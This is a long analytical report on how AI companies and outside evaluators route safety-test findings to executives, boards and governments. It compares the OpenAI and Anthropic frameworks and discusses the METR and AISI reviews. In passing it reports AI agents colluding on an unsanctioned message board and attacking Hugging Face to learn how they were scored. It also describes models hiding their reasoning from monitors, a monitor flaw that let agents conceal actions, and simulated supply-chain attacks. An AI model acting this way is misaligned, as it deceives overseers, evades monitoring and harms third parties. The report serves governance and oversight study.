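Many people in AI companies already do part of this job without the title. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022), people who worked on AI ethics often described themselves as translators and facilitators between groups. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues studied what such translation involves in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023). They interviewed 17 people and held workshops with 12, including six of the interviewees. The 23 participants came from 17 companies and included data scientists, designers, product managers and engineers.

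Technical staff tended to judge a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers knew what worried users but not how to turn a worry into a test. Some participants did what Deng and colleagues call "bridging work" to connect the two groups. One product manager turned regular team meetings into joint evaluations, where everyone discussed what the model's false alarms and missed cases would mean for the product. A designer drew diagrams during such meetings showing how colleagues' measures were related, and found that people began to use the same terms. A data scientist worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained statistical measures of fairness through situations in their healthcare service.

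They also learned that scores get attention. One product manager scored fairness work from 1 to 10 because "Engineers, they just don't like low scores". Others used numbers for the same reason but worried that the numbers left out much of what mattered. A liaison has the same temptation with an executive, who may respond faster to "severity 8 out of 10" than to a description of the leak, but understand the leak no better.

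After the company repeatedly rejected their fairness checklist, a data scientist's team added their questions to a privacy questionnaire that every product team already had to complete before launch. A liaison could similarly get test findings onto the agenda of an existing launch meeting, which is easier than persuading executives to attend a new one.

In Deng and colleagues' study, coworkers often didn't notice this work. One engineer wrote training material in her spare time, and most of the companies left fairness work out of annual reviews. Participants feared that the work would depend on a few motivated people, who could burn out or leave. The study relied on the accounts of volunteers who cared about fairness. They were also mostly explaining things to coworkers, not to someone about to approve a release, so the study describes useful techniques without showing that they change decisions.

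AI companies have since advertised jobs that include some of these duties:

- Anthropic has sought a manager for model evaluations to be the "critical bridge" between research, product and other teams, from early development to launch (Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Model Evaluations*).
- OpenAI has sought a safety programme manager to combine information from research, engineering, legal and other teams, and to track safety reviews and tables of risks before launches, according to an OpenAI posting.
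- Another Anthropic posting is for someone to keep evaluations, risk reports and board approvals on schedule as the company launches models more often.
- OpenAI's head of preparedness must guide the interpretation of evaluation results and make sure they inform launch decisions (OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness*).

The written duties of OpenAI's head of preparedness come closest to covering the whole job of carrying findings to decision-makers, but the same person builds the evaluations and oversees the safeguards. This gives them enough authority to be heard, but it also means they have to explain the limits of their own tests. The post has also lacked continuity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reports that OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Madry in 2024, that the two executives who took over his duties moved on, and that the post had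 no permanent holder by December 2025.

Programme managers have a different conflict. Anthropic has advertised for someone to report risks to leadership and also keep launches on track. Anyone with both duties has a reason to describe a serious finding as manageable. They may not do so, and a job advertisement shows only what the company wanted. But a company that relies on its launch manager to report bad news should give testers another way to reach the same executive.

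### Ten minutes with the chief executive

Suppose the committee delayed the office assistant by two weeks. Engineers added a filter, and the expert made 100 new attempts on the release version, three of which succeeded. She insists that these three successes block the release, the product lead disagrees, and the liaison has ten minutes with the chief executive.

Before the meeting, the liaison needs to know what the expert means by "blocks". If company policy forbids releasing a product with a known leak, the chief executive should know that releasing this one would require granting an exception. The liaison checks the minutes and finds that the committee asked for 100 attempts but never agreed how many successes it would accept. No rule settles the matter, so "blocks" is the expert's own judgement.

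He then asks the expert and the product lead to read the three transcripts together. They agree that the data was real and that the filter missed it. The product lead argues that 97% of attempts failed and that only customers' own staff can log in. The expert replies that a user who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 46% chance of getting data. The product lead accepts the arithmetic but expects the monitoring system to lock the account long before the twentieth attempt, though nobody has tested this.

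The liaison now has a much smaller disagreement to explain. He might open the meeting like this:

> You plan to tell customers at noon that we will release on Monday. The new filter stops most attempts to extract private data, but 3 out of 100 got through on the version we are about to ship. Nobody disputes that result. Our tester would not release, because a user can keep trying. The product lead would, because the monitoring system should lock the account after a few attempts. We have never tested the lock, and a test would take until five o'clock. No company rule decides this, so the decision is yours. Both of them are on the phone.

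Presenting both views takes less than a minute, which leaves most of the meeting for questions. The expert and the product lead should approve the sentences about their views beforehand. The liaison doesn't call the problem "a moderate concern" as a compromise, because neither of them thinks that. Having both on the phone protects them from a bad paraphrase, but a senior product lead could easily dominate the call, so the expert should speak first.

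The chief executive may well ask what the liaison would do. Kent thought analysts should compare the options when asked, without choosing one. That seems too strict here, since the liaison can fairly point out that five hours is a short delay compared with the two weeks already spent. He should be more careful about saying whether to release if the test goes badly, because that depends on how much a leak among a customer's own staff matters, and he has no special knowledge of that. If he takes sides, whoever loses the argument will probably bypass him next time.

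If the customers can't wait until five, the liaison can't resolve the dispute, and the chief executive has to decide without the test. Either way, the liaison asks the chief executive to restate the finding before the meeting ends, and sends both colleagues the decision and the reason for it that afternoon. If the chief executive chooses to wait, the liaison's note should also record what happens if the account doesn't lock, so that the expert doesn't have to win the same argument again at five.

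## How AI companies route findings to their leaders and boards

In the office assistant example, nobody had agreed how many successful attacks should stop the launch, and the liaison depended on the chief executive having ten minutes free. The largest AI developers have written rules for the most dangerous abilities their models might have. Their published safety policies describe which reports include the findings, who reviews those reports and who decides. The policies show less about how people use their authority than about who has it, because companies keep most of the resulting paperwork private.

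### OpenAI's two reports

The April 15, 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyber attacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, for instance, a model reaches High if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat.

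When OpenAI has a new model that may have reached a capability threshold, testers run automated evaluations on a version that almost never refuses, to measure what a determined attacker could get out of it. For each evaluation, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. The scores, and anything that affects how to interpret them, go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company.

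The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it hasn't and recommend no further action, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study, before deciding. The group also considers how reliable the evaluations are, so a high score doesn't automatically count as crossing the threshold.

If the model has crossed the threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could contribute to severe harm in the proposed release, the safeguards against each one, how well those safeguards work, the remaining risk and any important gaps in information. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or judge the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a more restricted release.

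The two reports together cover the model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI does not specify which team writes either report. It also doesn't require the reports to describe the downsides of a delay, so executives have to get that information from somebody else.

The group also considers what other developers have released. If a rival has released a similarly dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. The same test result can therefore lead to different advice depending on what else is on the market.

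### Who can overrule the Safety Advisory Group

The chief executive, or someone they designate, decides whether to deploy a model and accepts any remaining risk. The decision-maker doesn't have to follow the Safety Advisory Group's advice and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" according to the framework.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who has the last word within the group. The chair's final say is sensible because the group could otherwise hold up a release by failing to reach a conclusion, which would give it a veto that nobody intended. Members are supposed to make their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which also makes sense because executives are more likely to accept a narrow request than a sweeping one. But the one-year terms mean that members are advising someone who can decline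 to reappoint them.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from the leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. Under the framework, the committee gets "visibility into processes", but nobody has to send it the two reports before a release, and directors can't reverse a decision they don't know about. OpenAI's directors also had formal authority in 2022, but one of them learned about the Bing test in a hallway.

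OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, but it makes no matching promise about an executive who rejects the group's advice. It does say it will publish its reasons for major deployments, with redactions where necessary. An internal record of the executive's reply would be more useful because it could include details the company has to remove from a public statement.

The framework sets no time limits in days. Its only provision about speed is a fast track that lets the group handle a report urgently if a severe risk develops quickly. It does not guarantee members a minimum time to read, which was the difficulty before the GPT-4o launch. This version also gives lower priority to safety drills, in favour of continuous red teaming. Red teaming is better for finding faults in a model, but a drill can show whether an urgent warning gets from a tester to the chief executive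 in an afternoon.

### Findings outside the framework

Under these rules, most of the findings described so far would not go to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The sycophantic GPT-4o update came out nine days after the date on this version of the framework, which doesn't include flattery among its tracked abilities. An office assistant's leak of customers' addresses wouldn't qualify either. Such findings go through ordinary launch reviews, about which OpenAI has published much less.

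Persuasion is a complicated case. The 2025 version of the framework removed it, on the grounds that its risks did not fit the definition of severe harm, and left it to usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. This document covers harmful manipulation, as well as cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control.

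OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, and the newer document applies its relevant parts to particular legal duties. If a tester finds that a model is dangerously good at manipulating people, that finding may therefore be covered by only one of the documents. Someone at the company has to know both well enough to send the finding to the right people.

### Astra and the promised update

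In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it had no models with Critical abilities and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. If a model reached it before then, the company would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

By August 18, 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model as Critical, linked to the April 2025 framework, and set out the safeguards that Critical abilities required.

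This was not clearly a breach, because OpenAI had written only that it expected to update the framework first. It had paused some work on Astra in August, and nobody in 2025 could have known exactly what would contain a model that did not yet exist. Still, a weakness of the rule is that work must halt until the company specifies adequate safeguards, but the company, which wants to resume work, also decides what counts as adequate. An outsider can check that OpenAI wrote a standard, but can't easily tell whether OpenAI based it on the evidence or on what was achievable by the launch date.

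OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases for training have since allowed an individual reviewer to veto a training run, a power that no member of the Safety Advisory Group has over a release. In November the company wrote that its determinations at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee.

That wording is looser than the 2025 framework, which has the group review the reports for every deployment the framework covers. OpenAI now makes determinations at more stages and may want to spare the group the minor ones. That would be reasonable, but someone below the group would then have to decide which ones are minor, and OpenAI has not explained how that would be decided.

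### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives both accounts and notes that the newspaper did not withdraw its report.

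The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree less than it seems about whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had assigned responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI's spokesperson described separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team since February, moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. Whether this counts as disbanding the team depends mostly on whether "team" means a group of people working together or a set of responsibilities.

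The Next Web makes a case for both a central team and specialists who sit beside the engineers. A central team can see how risks in different fields combine, and regulators and staff know whom to hold responsible. But the company can also end up filing warnings with a central team without acting on them, and specialists beside the engineers may understand the model better. Kent and Kendall had a similar disagreement about intelligence analysts.

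The 2025 framework never mentions a Preparedness team, so the reorganisation didn't break its rules, and the Safety Advisory Group still exists. Bad news still reached OpenAI's leaders, since the company restricted work on Astra in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. But both decisions came while politicians and journalists were watching the company closely. A worrying result in an ordinary month would be a better test, especially if it didn't fit clearly within one specialist's field.

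### Anthropic's capability decisions

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company therefore had to determine whether a model had reached a capability threshold.

Staff wrote a Capability Report, in which they had to argue that the threshold was still far enough away and recommend what to do about deployment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether to proceed. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member responsible for making the policy work. Under version 2.2, the officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions, proposing changes to the policy and dealing with reports that the company had broken it. If the chief executive and the officer chose to proceed,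 they first had to send their decision, the Capability Report and any feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The Trust is a separate body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, and it has chosen members of Anthropic's board. When it appointed Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its management and investors.

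This procedure gave the board and the Trust the full report before the company acted, which OpenAI's framework does not promise its directors. But the policy did not require their approval before release, and a report delivered an hour before launch would have met the requirement.

The main strength of version 2.2 was its narrow question, with consequences agreed in advance. That worked less well as models improved. In its February 2026 caveat about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic conceded that ruling out a threshold now took more subjective assessments than it would like. If nobody can say with confidence whether a model has crossed the threshold, a yes or no leaves out most of what an executive needs to know.

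### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic rewrote the policy that month as version 3.0, partly to make its decision-making more transparent and accountable. The central document is now the risk report, which Anthropic issues every three to six months to quantify risk across all its deployed models. Anthropic has to weigh benefits against risks in the report, so a finding of "below the threshold" is not enough.

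A single report covering every model can show their total risk. If three models each add a small risk, three separate reports might each give no reason to change anything. But a report that comes out every few months may not coincide with a release. Anthropic also updates its account of individual models between reports, and version 3.3 of the policy revised how it does this. These updates matter more than the main report to someone deciding on a Monday launch.

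Version 3.0 also softened Anthropic's commitment to pause. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but this freedom gives a tester much less support in arguing for a pause than an obligation would.

Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the Trust a larger role. Anthropic must now brief it regularly, though the company's summary of the change doesn't specify how often. The Trust can also ask for an external review of a risk report, and it approves the company's choice of reviewers. These two powers are probably more useful than the briefings, because Anthropic's own staff presumably prepare the briefings and choose what to include, whereas an external reviewer can raise issues the trustees didn't know to ask about.

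The Trust can also speak publicly through the trustees' commentary at the end of Anthropic's annual *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026). A yearly commentary can't influence a particular launch, but trustees who felt the company hadn't kept them informed could use it to complain.

Anthropic put version 3.4 into effect on July 8, 2026, the fifth version in less than five months. Frequent revision lets the company correct mistakes quickly, but anyone comparing two findings has to check which version each one refers to. For instance, version 3.3 changed the threshold for producing novel chemical or biological weapons, so "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing in June as it did in April.

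### Decisions about internal use

A procedure that begins when a company prepares a public release misses models that only its own staff use. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers agents used only inside the company if they are significant and substantially more capable than earlier ones. It also requires a model at the High cyber threshold to have protections against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

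Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, claims that this second framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei replied at length in public to Calvin's wider criticisms, listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

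If Calvin is right about the compliance framework, Anthropic may still hold internal reviews under the main policy or by habit, but an employee worried about internal use would have to rely on the main policy. The risk report is the most promising route there, because Anthropic must use it to justify training models as well as deploying them.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Four other large developers published safety frameworks in 2025. The details below come from those versions, and any of the companies may have changed its procedure since.

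Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 is the clearest about who decides. Staff send the results of capability tests, before and after safeguards, to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, along with a recommendation. Staff have to argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The officers or their delegates make the final decision. They also have to judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do, which is useful because it requires them to consider how the testing went.

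Under Google DeepMind's framework of the same month, staff draw up a response plan when a model reaches an "alert threshold", a warning level set below the point of real danger. Corporate bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council then review and approve the plan. This wording lets Google choose the committee, so an outsider can't tell which one gave final approval for a given model. In September 2025 the company extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments, for certain dangerous abilities.

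Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, a leadership team considers the risk that remains after safeguards. It can approve the release, ask for more testing or require further protections. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has similar options, but Meta's team makes the decision itself. Meta's framework does not name the leaders or their posts. xAI's framework of August 2025 assigns "risk owners" to particular risks, which tells staff whom to approach about a problem, but a risk owner can't necessarily stop a launch.

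### Channels for staff who disagree

Testers need another way to reach the company's leaders if a manager doesn't pass on their findings. At OpenAI, employees can request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, so testers can check whether their findings were included. Anyone who suspects that the company has violated the framework can report it under the Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate such reports.

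Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff could report suspected violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and take complaints about that officer to the board. The route to the board matters because the officer helps make the decisions that people might complain about. In early 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which is much easier for a junior employee than making an accusation. Microsoft's 2025 framework also lets employees report concerns anonymously and protects them from retaliation.

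California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel to employees who work on the most serious risks. The company must give an employee who makes a report monthly updates on its investigation, and must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. With quarterly reporting, a warning could easily reach the board after the model is on sale.

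These channels are mostly for reporting broken rules or serious danger. Suppose the chief executive has read both reports, listened to the Safety Advisory Group, and accepted a risk that a tester thinks is outrageous. Nobody has violated the procedure, so the tester may have nothing to report except a disagreement. OpenAI's training guidelines require a written dissent and a reply in such cases. Its release procedure could do the same, for instance by attaching any tester's objection to the Capabilities Report.

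OpenAI limits how its staff can use outside assessors. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations OpenAI has taken on seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.

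OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for giving them statements about things they learn informally. A company with valuable secrets needs some control over who discusses them, but an employee who wants to complain about OpenAI's leaders without their knowledge can't use a channel that requires Apollo to tell OpenAI first.

### What employees told Axios

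In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that in November 2026 many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' debates. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another proposal was to keep the best models inside the companies.

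Several employees felt that their leaders had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Researchers and other staff also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Better briefings could help leaders understand the risks, but would do much less to change the priorities of those who put profits first.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson cited a delay to the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Neither spokesperson addressed whether executives are out of touch, and leaders can misjudge a particular model even when their company has adopted stricter requirements.

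Public statements give some reason to think that leaders are aware of the danger in general. Sam Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. In September Anthropic's alignment lead, quoting an essay by Amodei, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". But leaders who believe that AI is dangerous may still not know about bad results from recent tests.

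Two dozen sources are too many to dismiss as one person's grievance, but they are unlikely to be typical, because contented employees have less reason to talk to a reporter. Mills does not identify a finding that failed to reach an executive or a recommendation that an executive overruled. The article is therefore evidence of distrust, but it can't show where the procedures failed, if they did.

It also raises a problem that no reporting procedure can solve. Some sources said that the most advanced models hide or misstate their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Testers who rely on that reasoning may report a mistaken finding in good faith, and every later reviewer may follow the rules correctly without catching the mistake.

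### Did people follow the rules?

The best evidence about compliance comes from Anthropic's account of its own lapses. In October 2024, after the first year of its policy, the company listed four problems. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had changed the tasks in a test of autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required an update. Some evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish a safety margin that the policy required.

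Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The missing techniques look the most serious, because a test without them can underestimate what a model can do. The company's internal Capability Report disclosed the omission, so in this case the document meant for decision-makers included a caveat about weak testing.

The company responded to the late evaluations by extending the interval to six months, so that teams would not rush. That may well have produced better tests. It also shows that a company can end a breach by loosening the rule. A compliance record that lists only breaches would then look better even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

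The public evidence on OpenAI consists mainly of its decisions. The company restricted Astra and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but in neither case has it published the Safety Advisory Group's advice or the chief executive's response. So outsiders can't tell whether the procedure produced these decisions or whether alarmed executives would have made them anyway. There is also no public count of how often the leadership has rejected the group's advice.

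In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on these allegations, but the case could reveal documents that the companies' voluntary reports leave out, such as emails about who read a warning and when.

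### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their procedures in enough detail to compare. The last column lists only what newer versions of Anthropic's policy introduced, so it does not cover all of the current policy.

| | OpenAI's framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Introduced by Anthropic's versions 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) |
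|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Capability Report and Safeguards Report | Risk report on all deployed models |
| Review | Safety Advisory Group | Feedback from internal teams and outside experts | External review at the Trust's request |
| Decision | Chief executive or a delegate, who can reject the group's advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company must explain whether benefits justify risks |
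| Board and Trust | Board committee can demand reports; board can reverse a decision | Both receive the decision and the report before the company proceeds | Trust gets regular briefings and approves external reviewers |
| Timing | Fast track for urgent risks, with no fixed number of days | Evaluations at six-month intervals | Risk report every three to six months, with updates in between |
| Staff concerns | Raising Concerns Policy; summaries of results on request | Anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer | More reporting channels and informal inquiries |

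## How outside evaluators' findings reach companies and governments

Outside evaluators have to negotiate for access to the model and to the company's leaders, which internal testers already have, and often for the right to publish what they find. They are useful because they may notice things that insiders miss, and most have less to gain from a launch.

### The path of an outside finding

In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher between July 21 and August 11. Under the access agreement, the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

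The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a private 61-page report and told the researchers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The researchers had not verified the fixes when they published a broad summary on October 22, about ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

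OpenAI therefore controlled what the researchers could see, what happened to their findings and how much the public learned. The researchers mainly controlled their own analysis and the private report.

Confidentiality and late access cause different problems. OpenAI's leaders could read all 61 pages, but confidentiality kept outsiders from judging whether the response was good enough. Late access affects the deployment decision itself, because the evaluator may have little to report by the launch date.

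NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a biology evaluator, five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then got only four of those days. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

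Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power. If an evaluator refuses bad terms, the company can release the model without the evaluator's findings.

Even a mild restriction on publication can hide useful evidence. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download, and recommended clearer criteria for the company's capability thresholds. OpenAI published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, with reasons. METR (2025) then wrote its own summary, comparing an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version to show how the company had followed up on this advice. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR removed it without changing its conclusions, but readers lost some of the evidence about whether an outside recommendation had made a difference.

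METR has since obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies had no right to approve publication, though METR cautioned that it had not designed this pilot to provide robust accountability.

### Testing by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before and after release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in October 2024, describes its first year of this work. AISI thought the science was too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe. It could still use its tests to check a company's claims, find weaknesses for the company to fix, and warn the government about new risks. A state evaluator can also use national security expertise that a private one lacks.

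The institute found it hard to test rigorously before a launch, so it was trying out three tiers of testing. A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next.

| Tier | Methods | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Custom attacks, close reading of examples, some expert red teaming | 1–2 weeks |
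| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes uplift studies | Several weeks |

This is a sensible way to use limited time, but a serious concern that passes through all three tiers could take more than a month to investigate. AISI reportedly had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. By its 2024 estimates, that is barely enough for the automated tests, and it warned against making strong claims from those alone. AISI may well have become faster since. It also did not know how often the light tests would miss a danger and so leave the slower tests unstarted.

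Evaluators sometimes need repeated contact with the developer to reach a finding. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked and later tested the released version. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, so a report written at that point would have been wrongly reassuring. After further analysis, CAISI combined the flaws with a way of misleading the agent and produced an attack that worked about half the time.

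OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. AISI, which was testing safeguards against biological misuse, met OpenAI weekly and sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Both accounts rely on OpenAI's version of events. They also concern faults that engineers could fix without canceling a launch. They show that outside findings can improve safeguards, but provide little evidence about whether those findings can stop a release.

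### When OpenAI learned of the Astra findings

On September 28, 2026, UK AISI reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, switched off.

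AISI's post appeared 25 days after OpenAI released Astra on September 3, but OpenAI must have known the result by September 8. By then, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post from the software security company Socket, had described the evaluation. Because AISI tested a pre-release version, OpenAI probably had at least a preliminary result before the release, but these dates don't prove it.

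If OpenAI had the result in time, its decision-makers faced conflicting evidence. Socket also describes a simulation in which Astra received 34 serious misbehaviour flags across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra looks safer than Sol in that simulation but more dangerous in AISI's results. Both results could be right, since a model may misbehave less often overall but more often in one kind of situation. A release committee would need to see them together. It would also need to know how Astra behaved with the classifiers on, because AISI's rates do not describe the product customers received.

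Testing of this kind can cause harm. In the summer of 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI says AISI had given the agents live internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers on OpenAI's model. It also says that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 involved another company's models. AISI disclosed the incident and later tightened its security. Developers have a legitimate reason to set conditions when an evaluator wants a powerful model without its safeguards, but those conditions can limit what the evaluator finds.

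### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

METR also reviews companies' own risk reports, in which a developer argues that the risk from its models is acceptable. METR examines whether the evidence supports that conclusion. This requires less access than a full investigation, but METR may miss a danger that the developer never considered.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version would leave out. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment.

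The next review seems to have changed the document. METR examined a version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated February 11, 2026, then received a revised version on March 3. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the revised version generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in some places. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision.

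METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. One section argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR additional private material, and METR reviewed the section, then updated its review to account for expected changes to the report. In the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

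The conclusion could still be correct, so METR's objection is not evidence that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. But the argument gave an executive who relied on it in February less reason for confidence than it appeared to. METR published its objection on May 8, three months after the model's release, so it could influence only later decisions.

METR says it also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, publishing one review on October 20 and the other on November 5. Reviews published this late help the next report more than the current release. To influence a release, METR would have to see the draft and send its objections before Anthropic decided whether to deploy.

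### The Hugging Face investigation

METR had a different job after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It had to reconstruct what the agents had done and why. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit at first had two days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

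In a report published on August 26, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The number of messages is probably more reliable than the explanation of the agents' motives, which took more interpretation.

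It is hard to tell what OpenAI changed because of the investigation. The company had already restricted its research systems and paused some training before August 26, so the published report can't have caused those changes, though the investigators may have shared early findings that did. On September 9 OpenAI amended the Astra system card to explain how one of its tests related to the incident, and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable. These clarifications are useful, but nothing links them directly to METR's report.

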